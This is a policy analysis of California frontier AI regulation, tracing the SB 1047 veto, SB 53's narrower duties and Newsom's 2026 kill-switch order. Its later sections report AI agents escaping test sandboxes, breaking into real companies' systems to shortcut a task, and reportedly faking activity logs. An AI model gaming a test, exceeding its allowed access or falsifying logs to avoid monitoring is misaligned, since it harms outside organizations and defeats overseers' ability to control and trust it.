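Much of the message reads like an argument for regulation. Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, called for "proactive guardrails", and said bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences.

He also accepted that California might have to act alone, "especially absent federal action by Congress". This contradicted several opponents who had asked him to stop the bill. Both chambers of commerce had argued that the federal government was already handling the matter. Lofgren praised the veto in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), and repeated that AI safety was a federal issue.

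Requiring developers to be able to shut a model down is a clear example of a proactive guardrail, so these concessions left room for such a requirement in a later bill. Wiener said he was glad Newsom agreed the risks were real, but that he would have welcomed the criticisms while the Legislature could still amend SB 1047.

### Newsom's public remarks and the lobbying on both sides

Newsom had sounded more worried about the economy in public than he did in his veto message. On 17 September he appeared with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at the company's Dreamforce conference. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," Newsom said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He warned that signing the wrong bills over a few years could seriously damage the state's competitiveness, and he called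 some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical".

He also said he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones. "I can't solve for everything," he added, according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). Wiener rejected the idea that the dangers were hypothetical. He told the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED that AI might make it easier to build a chemical weapon or shut down the electric grid, but that these were harms "people are trying to perpetrate today".

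Newsom came closest to the argument about kill switches at Dreamforce, when he spoke of a chilling effect, "particularly in the open source community", as quoted by the law firm Covington & Burling. Li and Lofgren had both linked kill switches to open source. But the critics' larger complaint on behalf of open source was about liability for what other people did with a model, and Newsom did not say which concern he had in mind. His veto message did not mention open source.

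A few days before the veto, Newsom said the bill had "created its own weather system" and that the right decision seemed to depend on "who the last person on the call was". *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an "intense lobbying campaign" by the technology industry. Meta, Google and OpenAI all criticized the bill. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), but that sum also covered dozens of other policies.

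Some of the opposition came from Newsom's own party. Representatives Ro Khanna, Anna Eshoo and Scott Peters joined Lofgren and other House Democrats in asking for a veto, which GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called a rare move by members of Congress. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, told KQED that the bill was "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed". Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, opposed the bill to protect open source. Its leader, Mark Surman, compared the bill to a rule against producing raw materials because someone might make something dangerous from them, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024).

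Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, and the director J.J. Abrams and the actor Mark Hamill signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported a supporting statement from about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The management of three of these companies had criticized the bill or lobbied against it.

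Teri Olle, whose group Economic Security California Action co-sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on the "deep pocketed tech industry". Some evidence supports this. The Los Angeles Times found that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall, and that Benioff is godfather to his eldest child. Google and OpenAI both welcomed the veto, according to Campus Technology's *California Governor Vetoes AI Regulation Bill, Calls for More Targeted Approach* (2024). But Newsom also signed 17 other AI bills that month, and the industry's importance to California's budget gave him reason to care about it regardless of donations. His own remarks suggest that competitiveness mattered more than its brief mention in the veto message implies. Competitiveness is an argument against heavy regulation in general, and it would count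 against a shutdown duty only to the extent that the duty was expensive or drove developers away.

### What Newsom started the same day

Along with the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to supply the analysis he had found missing. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named three leaders: Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Newsom asked them to help develop "workable guardrails" based on a scientific study of the most advanced models' capabilities and risks. He also promised to work with the Legislature on the subject in its next session.

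Less than eight weeks before her appointment, Li had written that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". Newsom did not indicate that he chose her for that view, but one of the clause's best-known critics would now help decide what evidence and advice the state received.

He also signed SB 896, which required Cal OES to assess how generative AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure, including through events that could cause mass casualties. The agency was already studying energy systems with AI companies, and Newsom told it to examine water systems over the following year and communications soon afterwards.

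By December the experts were working as the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (*Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2024). The Office of the Governor of California (2025) released the group's final report on 17 June 2025, in time for the Legislature to use it in writing SB 53.

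## What SB 53 kept and left out in 2025

SB 53 requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety plans. The Legislature left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its rules for computing clusters and its yearly audits. It also defined reportable incidents so narrowly that an AI agent could break into another company's computers without its developer having to tell the state.

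### The expert report of June 2025

The experts Newsom appointed on the day of the veto published their final report less than nine months later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. It offered eight principles for lawmakers and described its general approach as "trust but verify".

AI companies know more about their models than any regulator does, so under this approach lawmakers should use that knowledge without simply trusting the companies. Companies would publish how they manage risks, and outsiders could check their claims. Bommasani and colleagues supported the case for independent checks with the examples of tobacco companies, which had suppressed independent research, and energy companies, which had documented the risks of climate change internally. They were careful not to accuse AI companies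 of the same motives.

The report also addressed Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. The experts described an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless, but if lawmakers wait for strong evidence, they may be too late to prevent harm. The experts proposed starting with rules that produce evidence, such as publication requirements, access for outside researchers and "adverse event reporting", the collection of reports of harm from products already in use. They suggested that reports be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, according to a July 2025 California State Assembly analysis of SB 53.

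The group that Newsom set up after vetoing Wiener's bill also rejected the idea that only past harm counts as evidence. It pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it could do enormous damage. On this point the group was closer to Wiener than one might expect. It also thought the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. Anthropic, for example, had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and new research suggested that models could often tell when they were being tested.

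None of the eight principles mentions shutting a model down, so Wiener could follow them closely without including a shutdown duty. One principle stresses that early design choices are hard to undo, which could support building in a shutdown procedure from the start, but the experts used it to argue for early risk assessment. It is unclear whether Fei-Fei Li's earlier criticism of the kill switch had any influence.

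### How the bill shrank between July and September

The Assembly's privacy committee at first strengthened SB 53. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee added independent audits to the bill and then approved it on 16 July 2025, despite renewed objections from the technology industry.

The committee's amendments also included a weaker version of the old shutdown clause. Developers would have had to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident, but the enacted law does not include this requirement. In the same July analysis, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*, Bennett (2025) called it "a disclosure requirement only" and contrasted it with SB 1047. A company could have legally answered "no," but people would have learned something useful from the answer.

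By September the bill had lost much more. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists changes that legislators had made in response to opponents:

- They removed the audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
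- They took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.
- They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They made companies' assessments of the risks of internal use confidential, where the earlier text had required publication.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Anthropic supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce wanted further amendments. The committee warned, however, that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes.

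### What the law requires

SB 53 imposes some basic duties on every frontier developer, even one that has only started training a model above the 10^26 threshold. Large frontier developers have many more duties.

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it responds to critical safety incidents. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these, so a company could comply with modest precautions as long as it described them honestly and carried them out.

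The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve at least one of three kinds of conduct by the model:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
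- evading the control of its developer or user

When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. They must send Cal OES summaries of the risks of internal use every three months, unless they choose another reasonable schedule.

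Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can go to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*,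 criticized late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer who discovers a danger outside her own job has to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of legal violations, even though many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Large developers face penalties if they fail to publish a required document, fail to report an incident, mislead the public about their risks or ignore their own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

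### What the Legislature dropped from SB 1047

| Subject | SB 1047, final text (2024) | SB 53, as enacted (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly | No duty |
| Computing clusters | Operators must check large customers and be able to shut down their resources | No duty |
| Audits | An independent audit every year from 2026 | No duty, but the framework must cover the use of outside assessors |
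| Dangerous models | A ban on using or releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Court orders | The Attorney General can seek an injunction | The Attorney General can seek civil penalties |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

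SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in at least one respect. A large developer can owe a penalty under SB 53 just for failing to publish its framework, while SB 1047's fines for developers depended on actual harm or an imminent threat.

SB 53 can still cover shutdown indirectly. A large developer must describe in its framework how it responds to critical safety incidents, and it could say that it will shut the model down. Since the law requires the developer to follow its own framework, the Attorney General could seek a penalty if it broke that promise. But a developer doesn't have to make the promise, and one that does can later remove it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to write that it "may" restrict or withdraw a model. The law also doesn't require developers to rehearse a shutdown or let an outsider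 check that it works.

SB 53 also leaves out the ban and the injunction clause, which matters almost as much. It keeps existing legal remedies in place, so the Attorney General might be able to get a court order against a dangerous model under another law, but SB 53 contains no shutdown duty for him to enforce.

The changes also help explain the veto. Two of Newsom's main objections to SB 1047, that it selected models by size and ignored how people used them, also apply to SB 53. The Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. Bommasani and colleagues had defended thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, so Newsom had some expert support for accepting one. Still, the two bills differed most in how much they demanded of companies, which suggests that the burden mattered more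 to him in 2024 than his objections about scope.

### Why a hack may not be a critical safety incident

Suppose an AI agent gets out of a test environment, breaks into another company's servers and copies private data. Nobody is hurt, and the cleanup costs a few million dollars. The agent's developer has to report this only if it fits one of the four categories in the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which AGORA's copy of the statute sets out:

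1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The agent in the example left its own model's weights alone and injured nobody.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. An autonomous cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The example falls far short.
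3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury. The developer has clearly lost control of the agent, but again there is no injury.
4. The model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

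Only the deception category could plausibly apply, because it requires no injury or damage. But the agent would have to deceive the developer, for example by falsifying its activity logs to hide what it was doing, and breaking into someone else's computers doesn't do that by itself.

SB 53's exception for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only if the evaluation was meant to provoke deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running when its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, in the summer of 2026. But that test measured hacking ability, so it would not obviously qualify. The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a bigger obstacle to applying the law, which does not explain how to measure the increase.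 A developer could argue that the agent was only trying to pass a test, and a critic could reply that an agent that will attack strangers and hide the evidence is a good example of increased risk.

Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES official, told legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. His conclusion was well supported for the categories that require injury or catastrophic damage. It looks more debatable for the deception category, because outside investigators reported later in August that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

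The July 2025 draft would have covered more incidents. It counted a loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", so the few million dollars of cleanup in the example might have been enough. It also counted the theft of weights whether or not anyone got hurt. The enacted law's whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which still includes weight theft that damages property, but the developer does not have to report such a theft to the state.

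Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack. That is plausible, since the bill's list of incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and the bill did not require an injury. But an incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made a similar argument against reporting the hack.

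A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrower definition, saying SB 53 was not meant "to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Some limit is reasonable, because too many minor reports could make the serious ones easy to miss. But the state could require companies to report autonomous break-ins without requiring them to report every stolen password.

### The law's first year

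In *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment on 10 November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues examined how California should implement SB 53. They wrote that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed were now "serious, documented concerns", with models exploiting unknown software flaws and accessing outside databases without permission. They called SB 53 "a critical first step" but thought California also needed to strengthen its system for evaluating models, prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

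Their study is more guidance than evaluation. It treats basic matters, such as how detailed a framework should be and how the state should sort through incident reports, as choices California still has to get right. The writers also have a stake in the approach. The lead writer, Scott Singer, was a lead writer of the 2025 expert report, and his co-writer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was one of the three leaders of the group that produced that report. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and a third writer has joined Cal OES. They know the law unusually well, but they are not neutral judges of whether "trust but verify" is a good idea.

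The record on compliance is unclear. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with a new model release, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In September the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can compare a company's published commitments with what it did, but they can't sue over the difference because only the Attorney General can seek the penalty.

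*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, a 2025 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had predicted this problem. It pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. At the August 2026 hearing, the privacy committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

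The public also has little information, because incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES must produce yearly anonymized summaries of the incidents it reviews, but only from 1 January 2027.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face hack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (2 October). In November he sued the company, blaming a lack of safeguards for the attack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state sued even though, according to Cal OES, OpenAI had not been required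 to report the incident.

Even a reportable incident might be hard to investigate. LaRoche (2026) noted in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state AI laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. The outside investigators of the OpenAI hack had the company's permission and agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. SB 1047's auditors would at least have had a legal mandate, although it was to check compliance once a year rather than to investigate particular incidents.

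### A first step or a weakened replacement

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to learn what to regulate. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes disclosure as "the information infrastructure that future AI policy will need". Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* similarly argues, from a free-market perspective, that the law avoids rigid technical rules while experts still disagree about what counts as dangerous behavior. Newsom's office told Mission Local that he had signed a law "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

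The approach has also spread, and a stricter one might not have. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus among states on requiring developers to publish their safety plans. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

Critics say the Legislature gave away too much to get Newsom's signature. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law and that legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions. The committee's list of amendments supports much of this. Newsom seems to have agreed that the law was modest, since ARI quotes him as saying it "does a little, not enough".

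Both descriptions are partly right, because a law can be the most that a governor would sign and still be too weak. Wiener has given some support to each. In July 2026 he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, and by September he was saying that events had proved the critics of SB 1047 wrong.

The case for SB 53 as a first step depends on whether it produces the evidence that stronger rules would need. So far it has done this poorly where it matters most. The state's best evidence about autonomous hacking came from companies that chose to disclose it, and if Cal OES read the law correctly, they weren't required to. Several provisions that legislators removed in 2025 would have generated evidence at fairly low cost. A broader incident definition might have required companies to report the hacks. Under the July disclosure clause, legislators would have learned which developers could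 shut down their models, and they could have used that information in 2026 when they began considering whether to require this ability.

The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot initiative that went much further, calling for a state AI safety commission that could issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm. The office estimated that the commission would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees and penalties on AI companies.

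By August 2026, OpenAI had asked California to toughen SB 53 after the Hugging Face hack, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The Next Web noted the company's change of position in its headline, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

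## The AI incidents of 2026 and Newsom's change of position

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers. When Newsom ordered the kill-switch study two months later, he cited such break-ins as one of his main reasons. The break-ins addressed much of his 2024 complaint about thin evidence. But by then OpenAI had come to support some of California's AI bills, the public was alarmed, and Newsom looked likely to run for president, so it is hard to say how much the break-ins alone changed his mind.

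### Agents that broke into real systems during tests

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. During a cybersecurity test, its experimental models left the test environment without human direction and got into the production systems that another company, Hugging Face, uses to run its business. The models were trying to "cheat" on the test, according to *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation*, a CNN article (Wright, 2026). They apparently attacked Hugging Face as a shortcut to completing their task.

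The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. The review began on 23 July, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026), and eventually covered more than 141,000 test runs. A week later, the company announced that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations, as *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported on 30 July.

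The three models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Moyo (2026), in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*. They were doing "capture the flag" exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system to find something hidden there. Irregular, an outside testing company, took part. The models' instructions described the test environments as sealed, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. One model accessed a production database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and the third scanned roughly 9,000 targets.

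These cases look somewhat less alarming than OpenAI's. According to Moyo, the Claude models treated what they found as part of a simulation, so the original error was human. But they still attacked real organizations, and a model that can't tell a practice target from a real company is also dangerous.

The delay in finding the incidents may be more worrying than the incidents themselves. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic did not start looking until 23 July, so at least one break-in went unnoticed for twelve weeks or more. Anthropic might not have looked even then if OpenAI had said nothing. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a low rate, but a company that runs that many tests should expect rare failures to keep happening.

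### Warnings from inside the companies

Some people in the industry had asked for more government control before the break-ins became public. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He thought biological risks and "serious AI autonomy risks" might soon follow the company's powerful Mythos model, and complained that legislation moves very slowly.

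By late July, employees of the leading AI companies had signed an open letter stating that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asking the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, but the signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders. Anthropic also endorsed the letter in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

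The warning that caught the public's attention came in early September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). In a viral post, he said AI companies were not acting responsibly even though they all believed the technology could threaten humanity's existence. Kuang reported that the resignation "set off a panic" and that Coxon's former colleagues were quick to agree with him. The resignation added no new data about what the models can do, but few outsiders could have made the accusation as credibly as Coxon, who had worked at both companies.

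On 12 September, a few days after Coxon left, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He listed loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the dangers. One of his two reasons for changing his mind was that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly that summer. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably.

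Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objected to letting the industry police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a fair reason to distrust a company's own plan for a slowdown, and it strengthens the case for giving the power to a government instead. In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for AI legislation.

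### The reasons Newsom gave in the order

An executive order usually opens with recitals, a series of "whereas" clauses in which the governor explains why he is acting. In the recitals of Order N-9-26, the Governor of California gave these reasons:

- There had been "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons".
- AI agents had defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases for months before anyone noticed.
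- "Many Americans and some within the AI industry, including company leaders" had called for slower development and stricter regulation.
- Federal action was not coming, because of "a failure of leadership by the President and Congressional leaders".

The order's recital on hacking is well supported. Its reference to months without detection fits the Anthropic incidents, and the companies had disclosed the facts themselves. The recital on industry warnings is also accurate.

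Newsom gave no examples of the bioweapon attempts. He may have been referring to a misuse report that Anthropic published that month, which Amodei's essay linked to when it mentioned cyberattacks and bioterrorism. His phrase "apparent attempts" does not make clear whether the people involved had any real chance of success or whether the AI helped them.

Newsom's complaint about Washington is only partly right. Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, but the Trump administration had spent part of the summer restricting the most advanced models, according to Fortune. Anthropic suspended two of them entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Fortune described the process as having few rules and little transparency. A fairer complaint would have been that the federal government was acting without a clear law. President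 Trump wanted faster development to compete with China and called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

The recitals also include a history of Newsom's AI policy, but the order never mentions SB 1047. He wrote that in 2024 he convened a group of world-leading researchers, whose report led to SB 53. He did not mention that he announced the group on the day he vetoed SB 1047.

### What he said before and after signing it

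Newsom told Politico in an interview published on 17 September that he might call a special session of the Legislature on AI or take executive action. A special session lets lawmakers take up a subject outside their regular calendar. He chose executive action and signed the order the next day.

Newsom said the state would speed up its oversight of AI "before it's too late" and that the stakes were "too high to wait or delay action", according to Wright. His language was more urgent than in 2024, when he had spoken of weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones. He also called on the federal government to regulate AI more strictly, according to Cirrone's *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (2026).

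The governor's office emphasized the kill switch in its publicity. Five days after the order, it released *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). In the full headline, the office promised that the experts would be "advancing creation of a 'kill switch'". This wording was again stronger than the order's.

On 23 November, after the experts and agencies had finished their report, Newsom told the Sacramento Press Club that he would love to call a special session but needed "a partner", according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). On 1 December he said he planned to issue another executive order the following week. It would let agencies start preparing for AI laws that the Legislature had not yet passed, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), another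 republished CalMatters article. He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, but did not name them.

When a reporter asked whether he was trying to influence the next administration, Newsom bristled and said he was doing his job, "so we can land the damn plane". The question was reasonable, since Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably be the one to sign or veto those bills. Becerra has called Newsom's report "a starting point that I will build on".

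### What had happened to his objections of 2024

The evidence had changed the most since 2024, when Newsom complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. By 2026 he had the experts' report he had commissioned, and AI agents had broken into the systems of at least four organizations, so skeptics could no longer call autonomous attacks hypothetical.

The new evidence supports wider incident reporting more than it supports a kill switch. Anthropic could presumably have stopped its models at any time if someone had noticed what they were doing. A shutdown duty might have helped if combined with better monitoring. Although the hacks do not show that any company tried to stop an agent and failed, they show why a company should be ready to stop one quickly.

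The hacks also don't settle the argument about catastrophes. Breaking into a company's database falls far short of bringing down a power grid, although some of the skills are presumably the same. In 2026, as in 2024, the people warning about mass deaths were still mostly making forecasts, but they now included more of the people running the companies.

No event explains why Newsom had dropped his objection to regulating models by size. He had already accepted a computing threshold in SB 53, and in 2026 he asked about a kill switch for the same "frontier models". If anything, the incidents supported SB 1047's focus on large models, because they involved OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the biggest developers in the world, and no small, specialized model.

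The incidents posed a problem for his argument that the law should consider the setting in which people use a model. These agents attacked real companies during tests, and some were experimental or internal models that ordinary customers could not use. A law that regulated AI only in hospitals or banks would not have covered these incidents. Newsom could reply that a hacking test is also a risky setting, and that a rule for such tests might have covered all of them. But he did not limit the 2026 proposal to risky settings.

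He had also worried in 2024 about damaging California's lead in AI. In the 2026 order, he wrote that "innovation and economic growth are fully compatible with appropriate guardrails". He cited SB 53 and the state's other technology laws as proof, and noted that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies were in California. This is weak evidence, because SB 53 had been in force for less than nine months and has no shutdown requirement, so it can't show how such a requirement would affect California's AI industry.

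A better argument is that requiring a kill switch should cost a company fairly little if it is already building one. Curi (2026), in *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety*, an Axios article, noted that Newsom's position on a kill switch matched what the leading AI companies were already working toward. She linked to a Reuters report of 2 September that OpenAI had told lawmakers it was building automated shutdown capabilities. The requirement could cost more for a developer with less money, or for one that wants to publish its weights, and OpenAI's plans did not change the situation of either group.

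### Did the evidence change his mind?

The simplest explanation is that Newsom changed his position in response to new facts. He had objected that the evidence was thin, and after it improved, he asked for recommendations on stronger rules. The recitals also suggest this explanation.

The timing suggests that the public reaction influenced Newsom's change of position at least as much as the hacks themselves. He signed the order 59 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, but only six days after Amodei's essay and very soon after Coxon's resignation. Kuang also attributed the change to growing public alarm.

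But governments often take two months to respond to events, and Kuang also reported that Newsom had been trying to respond to the hacks for several weeks. He may have wanted to deal first with the AI bills that reached his desk in September. A politician can also learn from a public reaction. If employees of the companies agree publicly that their own work might kill everyone, he gains information about the risk, and the political situation changes as well.

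Senator Wiener took the incidents as proof that SB 1047's critics had been wrong. He has a good case against anyone who called autonomous AI behavior a fantasy, but a weaker one against the critics who worried about liability and open-weight models. Those critics predicted how the bill would affect developers, and the events of 2026 could not test their predictions because the bill never became law.

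### A presidential run and a cheaper fight

Newsom also had a political reason to act. Curi called him a presumptive 2028 presidential candidate and wrote that he "wasn't going to sit this one out" while other Democrats took positions on AI. Former Vice President Kamala Harris had called that week for slowing the development of advanced AI. Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois, another possible candidate, promoted his state's AI bill on the day Newsom signed his order.

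The publicity around the order supports this reading. When the governor's office announced the order, it described Trump and Congress as "asleep at the wheel". Two months later, in *Does Gavin Newsom have any regrets?*, Miller (2026) summarized Newsom's unofficial campaign pitch as saying that California is amazing and Trump is dangerous. Newsom's praise for California included its AI regulation. An order about dangerous technology that Washington had failed to control fits that pitch well.

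Newsom's presidential ambition explains the speed and the tone better than it explains the policy. Becerra, who had just won the governor's office and was not preparing a presidential campaign, has also promised to put shutdown authority into law. He too had voters to please, but his support suggests that a California Democrat in 2026 could arrive at this position without presidential ambitions.

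The companies' change of attitude probably mattered more than it seems. OpenAI, which had criticized SB 1047, was now asking California to toughen SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic had also endorsed two bills on independent verification that Newsom signed about a week before the order.

OpenAI accounted for most of that shift, since Anthropic had cautiously favored SB 1047 in 2024 and Musk had supported it. OpenAI's support also had limits. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a Senate bill that would require independent evaluations of AI models every four months, while OpenAI backed a narrower version.

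Softer opposition made it easier for Newsom to act, but it gave him no reason to want a kill switch. Curi described California as filling the gap left by Washington while being largely aligned with the companies it was regulating. If Newsom supports a shutdown requirement only because the largest developers no longer object to it, he may be less willing to support the parts they still oppose, such as letting the state decide when to use it. The November report is some evidence against this, because his own administration recommended giving the state that power.

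### New verifiers, or the same policy all along

Newsom might also have decided that a kill switch was now practical because someone independent could check it. In the order, he asked about a switch that independent verification organizations (IVOs) would test continually. IVOs are state-approved outside bodies created by one of the September laws. This design improves on SB 1047, which relied on auditors whom developers would have hired themselves.

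The law doesn't explain the change well, though. Newsom had signed it only days earlier, so it looks like part of the same shift. No verifier had been approved yet, and the order gives GovOps until May 2027 even to publish the criteria for organizations to apply. If Newsom had thought in 2024 that a shutdown duty lacked only better verification, he could have said so in his veto message.

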